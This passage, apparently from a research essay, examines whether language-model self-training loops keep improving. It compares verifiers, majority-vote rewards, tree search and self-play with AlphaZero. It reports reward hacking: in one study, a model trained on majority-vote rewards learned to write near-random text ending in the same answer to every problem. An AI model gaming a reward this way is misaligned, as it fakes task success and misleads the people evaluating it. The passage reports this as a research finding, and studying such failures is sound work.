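Whether these loops stop after "a few rounds" depends heavily on what counts as a round. In STaR's standard schedule, the first round had 40 training steps and each later round had 20% more, so round 30 alone had 7,912 steps, about 200 times the first round's number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 solutions at a time and split each set across 16 updates, so its 10,400 updates amount to 650 rounds of generation. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had about 200 rounds.

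| Loop | Rounds of generation | Solutions per round | Different problems | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR on GSM8K, without hints | 36 | 7,473 | 7,473 | 36 |
| ReST-EM on MATH | 3 | 240,000 | 7,500 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 650 | 8,192 | about 208,000 | about 26 |

ReST-EM ran far fewer rounds than DeepSeek-R1-Zero but made almost four times as many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's larger advantage was in the number of different problems. That fits with the overfitting in ReST-EM and EvoCoT, where the models kept improving on their training problems but not on new ones. The number of problems may not explain the difference, though, because the models and training methods also differed.

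Singh and colleagues tested the value of repeated rounds more directly. They generated three times the usual number of solutions with the original PaLM 2-L and trained on them in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Updating the model between batches therefore added 1.6 points, and the single round produced about three-quarters of the total gain.

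Khatri and colleagues trained their model through thousands of small updates rather than in large rounds, and its progress on a fixed set of problems still levelled off, so the plateau is not just an effect of counting progress in rounds.

### Progress in commercial models

The leading commercial models' scores on hard math problems rose steeply through 2025 and 2026. But their developers can bring in new problems, better base models and human-written examples between versions, so this progress doesn't show that a closed loop can keep improving a model.

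DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, learned a great deal from its own solutions, but it also had a lot of other help in training. DeepSeek reports that it first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with more reinforcement learning, guided partly by models of human preferences.

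Other companies publish less. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, and that the computation used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Outsiders can't work out how much of the progress came from the models' own solutions.

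## Is the missing piece a reliable win signal?

The rules of chess determine who won a game, and they are as accurate for grandmasters as for beginners. They scored AlphaZero's games correctly however strong it became. A language model that checks its own reasoning has no such guarantee, because the same training produced both the reasoning and the check. If a model treats every number ending in 7 as prime, it may use 57 as a prime in a solution and then mark the solution correct.

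STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used answer keys to check the model's answers. Without a key, the model has to judge its own answers, and its mistakes in judging them limit what it can learn.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a verifier's usefulness by how much accuracy improves when it filters a model's answers. They call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

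gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, J(f) is its average accuracy, and g is the verifier. The term f[w(g)] stands for the model's answers after the verifier reweights them. In the simplest case, the weight w is 1 for an answer the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If the model learns to imitate the reweighted answers to within an error of ε, one round of training raises its accuracy by at least the gap minus ε.

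Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a problem are right, 30% contain errors that the model detects when it checks them, and 30% contain errors that it misses. Filtering out the answers with detected errors leaves 70% of the total. This raises accuracy from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%, so the gap is 17 points.

| Answers | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 57% | 57% |
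| Wrong, and the judge notices | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, but the judge accepts them | 30% | 43% | 43% |

If the model imitates the filtered answers perfectly, its accuracy after the first round is 57%. In the second round the judge accepts everything, so filtering changes nothing and the gap is zero. The judge's accuracy has also dropped, from 70% on the original answers to 57% on the new ones. Its standards haven't changed, but training has removed the errors it could detect, so it misses all those that remain.

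The table assumes the judge stays the same. In a real loop the model judges its own answers, and training might improve its judgment as well as its answers. The ceiling would then rise, as it does when a better network strengthens AlphaZero's search.

### Two or three rounds

Song and colleagues looked for such an effect in four of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 base models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered word problems from GSM8K, then checked its answers one by one, giving a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the answers it had accepted, then repeated the process. They also tried reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning.

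The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size of model. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. The gaps were small at the start, when filtering could add 4.1 points to the 7B model's accuracy of 53.2% and 3.6 points to the 72B model's 74.6%.

Those figures understate the larger model's advantage because it had fewer mistakes left to remove. Song and colleagues also divide the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible, then average the results over all problems. This relative gap was 14% for the 7B model and 22% for the 72B model. With some methods of checking, it rose steadily with the amount of computation used in the model's original training. Larger models could thus get more out of a round of self-improvement, but further rounds stopped helping them just as quickly.

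A larger initial gain did not guarantee that improvement would last longer, either. In another version, the 7B model gave no justification, and the researchers ranked its answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct". This produced an initial gap of 7.2 points, compared with 4.1 points from written checks, but the gap was almost gone after one round.

Part of the improvement in test scores came from formatting rather than judging. After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on. They had learned to put the final answer in the format the test required, so the scoring script stopped rejecting correct answers. Judged by test scores alone, this would have looked like better reasoning.

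Repeated rounds also made the answers less varied. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which means the models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but no longer solved some problems they had occasionally solved before. Suppose a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and otherwise gives the same plausible wrong answer. If it accepts the usual answer and rejects the unusual one, training will remove its only correct solution.

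Song and colleagues then used separate models as writer and judge, varying one at a time. The gap grew with a more capable judge and shrank with a more capable writer, whose mistakes were harder to spot. A model that judges its own writing therefore has to improve at both tasks together to maintain the gap, whereas AlphaZero only had to improve its play because the rules of chess already determined who won.

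### A better judge and a perfect one

If wrong verdicts cause the loss of variety, correct ones should prevent it. Song and colleagues tested this by repeating the loop on the 7B model with a fixed outside judge. In one run, the judge was the 72B model, and pass@k still fell at large k. The 72B model also accepted some wrong answers, and the 7B model settled on those. In the other run, they filtered with the true answers, and the decline disappeared.

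This is good evidence that bad verdicts, rather than training on its own output, reduced the variety of the model's output. It also suggests that using a much stronger model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. But Song and colleagues ran the experiment to explain the loss of variety, and draw no conclusion about how long accuracy would keep rising with true labels.

### Facts and puzzles

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models of different sizes answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, but filtering their answers added less than one percentage point at every size and sometimes lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to confirm a fact as to produce it.

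Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on sentences about invented facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures a made-up disease. The models could usually recognise the right drug before they could name it, and in most of them the gap closed as training continued. The ability to verify an answer also survived better than the ability to produce one when the models later learned unrelated facts.

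Both results can be right, because the tests differ in where the answers come from. In their main tests, Davidson and colleagues gave the models correct and incorrect answers to judge, while a self-improvement loop has to work with whatever the model writes. A model that can recognise a drug's name but can't produce it will rarely have the right answer among its attempts, so the filter has little to keep. Its recognition can also be unreliable. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

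Sudoku should suit self-improvement much better, since a finished grid is far easier to check than to fill in, but that helps only if the loop's judge can carry out the check. Song and colleagues used 288 small puzzles, each a 4×4 grid with one solution. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. The 7B version solved 2.1%, and filtering added nothing. A few lines of code can check a 4×4 grid without error, but the 7B model could not do so reliably even with the rules in front of it.

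### Letting the model vote

Another substitute for an answer key is a vote. The model answers the same problem many times, and training treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. This can work because the most common answer is usually more accurate than a single attempt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and every answer that agreed with the majority earned a reward of 1. They compared this with ordinary RLVR, which uses the true answers.

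At first the vote worked very well. The model roughly doubled its average score on three tests it had not trained on, whether its training problems came from MATH, past AIME competitions or DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mostly competition-level problems. When it trained on MATH or AIME, its best scores matched those of the model trained on true answers.

In the DAPO run, the model's score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving gradually. The peak was about three-quarters of the score that the model trained on true answers eventually reached. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the problems led to a similar collapse.

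By the end of training, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This earns a perfect reward because if all 32 answers to a problem are "1", then "1" is the majority answer and every attempt agrees with it. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward encourages consistency whether or not the consistent answer is right. Early in training, solving the problem was a good way to be consistent, but the model eventually learned an easier way, which was to give the same answer to every problem.

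He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Performance rose and then fell in nearly all the settings they tried. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding certainty about each next token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting lasted longer, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

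They also worked out what repeated voting does to a single problem. Let p be the model's probability of giving the majority answer. If training maximised the reward completely, while a penalty of strength β kept the model close to its previous version, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With a penalty for which e^(1/β) is 3, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but by less. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

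To observe this, He et al. trained the model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

### Why early gains can mislead

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. They trained the model to agree with those answers, and its scores on two math competitions still went up.

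So an early rise is weak evidence that the model is learning anything correct from the verdicts. He and colleagues attribute the rise to training that made the model more decisive in general, which helped on other problems where its first preference was right. Better formatting could also have contributed, as in Song and colleagues' experiment. The model didn't collapse, probably because such a small set of problems changed it very little. In a related test, training on up to 128 problems was safe for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

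Shafayat and colleagues found ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems delayed it for at least three passes and matched the results of training with true labels on the full set. Stopping early also worked, but choosing when to stop required a small set of problems with known answers.

Their other remedy counts against the idea that voting compounds. They collected majority answers from the original model and kept those labels fixed throughout training. This was more stable than taking new votes from the updated model and achieved about the same performance. If voting improved along with the model, as AlphaZero's search does, the new votes should have been clearly more useful than the original labels.

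### Can a model learn from its own samples?

A general argument predicts that self-judging loops must run out. In information theory, the data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model trained on human text about them, S a set of samples from the model, and M′ the model after training on those samples. If M′ depends on the world only through M, the chain is

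W → M → S → M′

and the inequality gives I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Filtering the samples by the model's own judgment makes no difference, since the judgment comes from M too. An answer key does make a difference, because it supplies information about W that did not pass through M.

Yet models do improve on their own samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly. If r(y|x) is the base model's own score for answer y to question x, the sharpened model approximately gives

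the y that maximises r(y|x)

Their mathematical results use the simplest such score, the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to the complete answer.

A model can need training to give its own most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time and the likeliest first token may not begin the likeliest answer. Suppose a model starts with "Let" 60% of the time and "First" 40% of the time. After "Let", ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "First", the model always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model always takes the likeliest next token, it starts with "Let" and gives a 6% answer.

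Finding the most probable long answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. A simple method is to sample many answers, keep the most probable, and train the model to produce it directly. This gives the model no new information about the world, but lets it use what it has with less computation. Huang and colleagues tested the sampling step with seven models on six tasks, and found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers was often more accurate than taking the most probable token at every step.

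This kind of improvement depends on coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers. If the best answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of including it. Huang and colleagues prove that a form of reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement. But the target is still whatever answer the base model scores highest, so the best possible result is fixed before training begins. If the base model scores a wrong answer highest, sharpening will make the model give that answer more often.

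### AlphaZero as a counterexample

AlphaZero had only the rules to learn from, so its success shows that a system can learn from its own computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show what the standard measures of information leave out.

One of those measures, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A fairly short program containing the rules, the training procedure and a starting value for the random numbers could in principle reproduce AlphaZero's final weights. By this measure, the weights contain hardly any more information than the program, even though they encode superhuman play.

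The paradox arises because the measure ignores limits on computation. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone, so training would add nothing. Everyone else has to spend most of their effort working out what the rules imply. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it. They add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee the structure will be useful for a particular task.

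The data-processing inequality therefore rules out less than it appears to. A model can't deduce the result of a football match it has never read about, but it could find the answer to a mathematics problem through computation alone, as AlphaZero found good moves, because the answer follows from the question. This fits Song and colleagues' results, where filtering did almost nothing for factual questions but helped with word problems.

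The remaining difference is that AlphaZero's computation has an external check. AlphaZero can badly misjudge a position, but the rules still determine whether the game ended in checkmate. When a language model grades its own algebra, the same misunderstanding can affect both the solution and the grade, and more computation may only repeat the error.

### How accurate must the signal be?

Few automatic checks are as dependable as the rules of chess. *EvoCoT* found wrong answers in its answer keys, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes errors in the checking itself. Language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while scripts that compare answers with a key tend to reject correct ones, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. These false rejections are especially common in mathematics.

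Learning can survive a lot of such errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a competition between right and wrong answers. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.4, and accuracy climbs towards 100%, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

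An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model to write programs and deliberately corrupted the test results.

| Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Best score on accurate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.869 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

Raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the score by only 0.023. At 50% the verdicts are random, so accurate verdicts can't explain the score of 0.781. These scores are the best reached during training, mostly from single runs, so they don't show whether performance lasted.

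This tolerance depends on the equation's assumption that the verifier's error rates stay constant during training, which doesn't hold in the worked example. The judge there accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones, so its J starts at 0.5, which should be enough to reach 100% accuracy. But it makes the same mistakes every time. Once training has removed the errors it catches, it accepts all the errors that remain, so J falls to zero and accuracy stops at 57%.

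The kind of error a verifier makes matters more than the number of errors. If it accepts wrong answers at random, training doesn't reinforce any particular one for long, and the mistakes average out. If it always accepts the same wrong answer, training makes that answer more common. A model that judges its own work is likely to make the second kind of mistake, because the same weights produce both its solutions and its verdicts.

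Self-judging can still work when the check is simple enough. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own answers, which required only basic arithmetic. Around step 200, its judgments became less accurate as it began to produce wrong answers that passed its own check. Their accuracy later partly recovered, and the true score kept rising throughout. Self-judging did much better than rewarding the model for confidence, but it was fragile. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking instructions the researchers tried, though a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

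### True labels are not enough

Bad verdicts are not the whole explanation for the plateau, because the loops of Zelikman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Khatri and colleagues all had answer keys and still levelled off. True labels do prevent the collapse into a single answer, and in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO experiment they allowed progress to continue after voting had failed.

A reliable signal therefore appears necessary for sustained improvement but not sufficient. "Reliable" here means free of mistakes that the model can learn to exploit, since occasional random errors do little harm. Even with correct results in its training games, KataGo remained weak against ring-shaped groups because ordinary self-play did little to expose the weakness.

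In the worked example, an answer key would keep only the 40% of answers that were right, and a model that imitated them perfectly would reach 100% in one round. The gap would then be zero, as it is on a problem the model never solves, and even a perfect verifier could not pick out better answers.

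## Is the missing piece a perfect simulator to search in?

A verifier can only choose among existing outputs, whereas AlphaZero's search produces better ones. The search relies on the rules of the game as a perfect simulator, so the simulator is a natural candidate for the missing piece.

### Knowing the next state and knowing its value

A simulator can mean a way of knowing what state follows a move, or a way of knowing how good that state is. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a series of moves, to recognise the end of a game, and to score any simulation that reaches it.

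A language model also has a perfect simulator, because the next state is always the current text plus the token the model adds. If the text is "The area is" and the model writes "12", the new state is "The area is 12".

The value of a state is much harder to know. No rule assigns a value to a half-finished argument or a half-finished game of chess, so both kinds of system have to learn which states are promising. AlphaZero has to use its network's estimate whenever a simulation stops before the end of the game.

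The task is probably harder in text. A chess position shows where every piece stands, and its value under perfect play follows from the rules. A half-finished solution may contain an unnoticed mistake, or it may be correct so far but not lead to an answer. Its value also depends heavily on which model has to finish it, since a good first step is of little use to a model that can't carry out the next one.

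Adding text also doesn't compute the consequences of what the text says. A chess simulator removes a rook from the board when a bishop captures it, but when a model writes "so x = 7", the text looks the same whether or not x is 7.

### The size of the search

AlphaZero's network has outputs for 4,672 possible chess moves. The program rules out the illegal ones, which usually leaves a few dozen. If the search spread its 800 simulations per turn evenly, it would visit each legal move about twenty times.

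A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, often more than 100,000. Its solutions are also much longer than a chess game. On 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones.

If a chess game has 80 moves with 35 choices each, the number of possible games has 124 digits. If a text has 8,793 tokens with 50,000 choices each, the number of possible texts has about 41,000 digits. Running 800 simulations before each token of such a text would take about seven million network evaluations, roughly the computation needed to write 800 complete solutions.

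These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, though. No program can search more than a tiny part of the chess tree either, and at the start of a Go game AlphaZero has only about two simulations for each possible move. AlphaZero succeeds because its network directs the search to a few good candidates. A language model can narrow its choices in the same way, since nearly all of the 50,000 tokens would be absurd at any given point. The search can also treat a whole line of reasoning as one move, which makes the tree far shorter, but then there is no list of legal moves.

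### A target for every move

In an 80-move game, AlphaZero's search gives the network 80 improved sets of move probabilities to learn from, as well as the final result. Sampling and filtering gives a language model one bit of information for a whole solution, indicating whether it is right or wrong.

That one bit doesn't identify the steps that mattered. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, every token in an answer received the same score. If a solution took a wrong turn on its third line and recovered on its tenth, training made both the wrong turn and the recovery more likely. This averages out because wrong turns are more common in failed solutions, but it takes many samples.

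Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after step A and 50% of the time after step B. It would need to finish about 200 solutions from each step before the difference stood out clearly from chance. A good value estimate, trained on similar problems, could rank step A higher immediately. The search could then give the model a better training target at that point.

### Does the simulator have to be perfect?

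DeepMind tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without using the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three learned functions:

1. One turns the current board into a hidden state, a list of numbers that only the network uses.
2. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, then predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
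3. The last predicts good moves and the likely result from a hidden state.

Training only requires MuZero's hidden state to support accurate predictions of moves, rewards and results for up to five moves ahead. The state doesn't have to describe the board, so MuZero can learn any internal version of the game that is useful for planning.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go with a smaller network. Its learned simulator also worked well in searches far longer than those used in training. The training searches took about 0.1 seconds, but in Go, MuZero matched the performance of AlphaZero's exact simulator even when both had ten seconds per move. Prediction errors could easily have built up over the longer searches, but they did no noticeable harm.

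Search helped much less in Atari video games, where improvement levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned simulator may have been less accurate there. Even so, MuZero set a record for average performance across 57 games.

So the search doesn't need a perfect simulator of the next state. But MuZero still had exact feedback, because it played its training games under the real rules, which determined every result. It learned to search without those rules by training on about two billion positions from these games.

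MuZero can explain only so much about language models. It had to learn what follows each move, whereas a language model doesn't have to learn what follows each token, because the next state is just the existing text plus that token. The harder part in text is estimating value, which MuZero learned to do from the results of real games, as AlphaZero did.

One of the Atari experiments does support the idea that search matters to the loop. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which estimates the future score after each action without searching. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search gives the network a stronger signal to learn from. In another test, MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man well with only six simulations per move, too few to try every available action, so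 search can be useful without being exhaustive.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to build a loop like AlphaZero's, and *DeepSeek-R1* briefly describes the attempt among the methods that didn't work. The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, then used MCTS to search for solutions one step at a time. A separate value model, trained in advance, guided the search. They trained both models on the solutions the search found, then repeated the process.

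They give two reasons for the failure. The number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess, so they limited how many the search could try from each point. As a result, the search sometimes got stuck on poor solutions because it hadn't tried the better path. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps accurately. Since the value model guided every step, its weaknesses affected all the data the next round would learn from.

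MCTS could still improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance. The difficulty was making the model better round after round.

The evidence is weak, though, because DeepSeek didn't publish any scores, the number of rounds or the size of the search. The researchers also say their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

R1 does some searching without a tree. Its long answers include checks, changes of direction and second attempts, which it learned mainly from rewards for correct results. A later attempt within the same answer can make use of an earlier mistake, which isn't possible across separate samples. But the model has to judge for itself when a line of reasoning has failed, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it still sometimes gets stuck on a wrong path.

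### Four rounds with rStar-Math

Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft got better results from tree search in *rStar-Math* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B over four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers. The model wrote each reasoning step as a comment followed by Python code. The search ran the code and discarded any step that caused an error.

Running code gives the search exact results for some steps, which ordinary text doesn't. Python can solve an equation, for example. But a program that adds two numbers when it should multiply them will still run without an error. Successful execution alone therefore doesn't verify the reasoning, although Guan and colleagues call the resulting solutions "step-by-step verified".

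The search also estimated the value of each step from the final answers. Every attempt that reached the right answer added 1 to the score of each step it used, and every failed attempt subtracted 1. A step's value was its score divided by the number of attempts that used it. If ten attempts used a step and eight succeeded, its value would be (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

These values were too noisy to use as exact scores, so Guan and colleagues used them only to find clear contrasts. At each point in a solution, they picked the two steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest. They then trained a second model to score the good steps above the bad ones, by reducing

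loss = −log σ(r(good) − r(bad))

Here r is the second model's score for a step, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. That model only has to learn that a step is better than one worth −0.5, not whether it is worth 0.6 or 0.7. This made DeepSeek's second problem easier but didn't solve it.

The table gives the results in percent. In the columns marked "with search", the model explored several solutions during the test and the second model chose the best.

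| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, one attempt | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 58.8 | – | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 60 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 67 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 78 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 90 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

The model improved in every round on both tests, but on MATH most of the gain came early. Without search, it gained 10.8 points in round 1, then 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6. Its single-attempt score on AIME rose more steadily, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the last increase was three more correct answers.

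This was not a closed loop, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, generated the training solutions in round 1. GPT-4 also wrote some of the problems. The small model eventually beat the larger one on MATH, by 78.4% to 75.3%, and scored twice as high on AIME, so it wasn't simply copying the larger model. But it remained behind on two easier tests, AMC 2023 and GSM8K.

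Guan and colleagues also changed the method between rounds. The search made eight attempts per problem in round 1 and 16 in round 2, and it began using the second model's scores in round 3. In round 4, they gave unsolved problems another 64 attempts, and up to 128 if necessary. Some of the later improvement therefore came from more computation and better methods, not from a fixed loop building on its earlier gains.

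### What the search added

Guan and colleagues also tested whether simpler sampling could have replaced the search in round 4. They generated solutions with the round-3 model in three ways and trained the same base model on each set. These are the resulting single-attempt scores, with the round-3 model for comparison:

| Source of training solutions | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
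| Round-3 model, for comparison | 75.8 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| Random sampling, correct answers only | 72.4 | 10.0 | 41.0 |
| Best correct answers from 32 samples | 73.4 | 13.3 | 44.7 |
| Tree search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.1 |

With random sampling, round 4 would have made the model worse on all three tests. Choosing the best correct answers gave mixed results, while tree search improved every score. This is good evidence that a better way of constructing solutions can extend a loop after ordinary filtering has stopped helping. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because tree search could make many more attempts at hard problems, so its training data included more of those problems.

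About five-sixths of the improvement in the search came from better judgment of unfinished solutions. When Guan and colleagues kept the round-1 solution writer and upgraded only the model that scored its steps, accuracy on MATH with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Upgrading both models raised it to 89.4%.

The loop ended after round 4 because the training set had few useful problems left. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the remaining unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19. Nobody knows whether the search would have kept improving with harder problems.

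A model can also use exact calculation without tree search. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a later system with 14 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning while running code. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt, compared with 50.0% for rStar-Math with search. The scores show that a strong result doesn't require an AlphaZero-style tree, but they don't isolate the effect of search because the systems differ in size and training. *rStar2-Agent* attributes some of the improvement to the model using the code's output to notice and correct mistakes.

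### From game searches to mathematics

Molfetta and colleagues also avoided searching through text by searching four small board games instead, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Their search programs used learned simulators similar to MuZero's and ran 50 simulations for each recorded move.

From each search, the researchers took the best move and, where possible, one alternative and one likely reply. They replayed these moves under the real rules and described the results in words, so the explanations could be exact about what happened on the board. The program's preference for a move was still an estimate.

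The best training method gave the model much more than one bit of feedback per answer. The model wrote a response, and a frozen copy with the same abilities was given that response along with the search record. Training then moved the model's probabilities at each token closer to the copy's.

This method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 24.1 to 36.6, but search accounted for only a small part of the gain. Molfetta and colleagues repeated the training with moves from a simple rule-based player that didn't search, and the average still reached 33.9. The search records added another 2.7 points.

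The benefit also depended on the model. These are the average mathematics scores:

| Model | Before | After training on rule-based moves | After training on search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking turned off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking turned on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Base had no training as an assistant, so it may have had more to gain from any practice at answering questions in the required form. But Llama-3.1-8B also started with a low score and didn't improve. Skills learned from game searches can apparently transfer to mathematics, but not reliably.

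The game programs stayed fixed throughout, and the improved language model never guided a new search, so the experiment shows transfer rather than compounding.

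## Does an equal opponent make the difference?

AlphaZero always played against a copy of itself. Both sides had learned the same things, so the games stayed about even from the first random moves to the end of training, and nobody had to pick opponents of a suitable strength. By contrast, when a model practises on a fixed set of problems, the problems get easier for it as it improves.

### Why even games teach the most

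Suppose a player wins with probability p, and a win scores 1 and a loss 0. Many reinforcement learning methods learn from the difference between the score and its average, which is p. A win then counts as 1 − p and a loss as −p. The average squared size of this signal is the variance of the result:

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is highest in an even contest, at 0.25. It falls to 0.0475, about a fifth as much, for a player who either wins or loses 95% of the time.

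GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt scores the same. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight succeed in 66% of cases (0.95⁸).

| Chance of success | Variance | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

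GRPO partly makes up for low variance by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the signal when only a few attempts differ from the rest.

A fixed opponent quickly becomes too easy. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a lead of 500 points means winning about 95% of games. A program that trained against a fixed opponent that matched its initial strength would therefore win about 95% of games after a tenfold increase in computation and 99.7% after a hundredfold increase, while still winning only half its games against a copy of itself.

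A researcher can also get even contests without a copy, by choosing opponents from a range of game programs or giving a language model problems that it solves about half the time. Khatri and colleagues did something similar by dropping problems that their model solved at least 90% of the time, which helped. But someone has to supply these opponents or problems, and the hardest of them sets a limit, while a copy improves whenever the player does. AlphaZero also depended less on even contests than language models do, because its search gave it a target for every move, even in one-sided games.

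### What self-play guarantees

Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, self-play converges to a minimax strategy, which on average doesn't lose to any opponent, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview. Brown earlier worked on the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker.

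The reason takes only a little algebra. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average result when the two players use strategies x and y, so that the second player's result is −u(x, y). The best result that the first player can guarantee against every opponent is

v = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)]

If the players take turns going first, neither has an advantage and v is zero.

A player's regret is how much better it would have done per game by using the single best strategy throughout, against the same series of opponents. Suppose that both players learn from their mistakes until their regrets are at most ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of all the strategies they have used, and ū the average result for the first player. Then

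max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ū ≤ ε

ū − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε

Adding the two lines gives

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε

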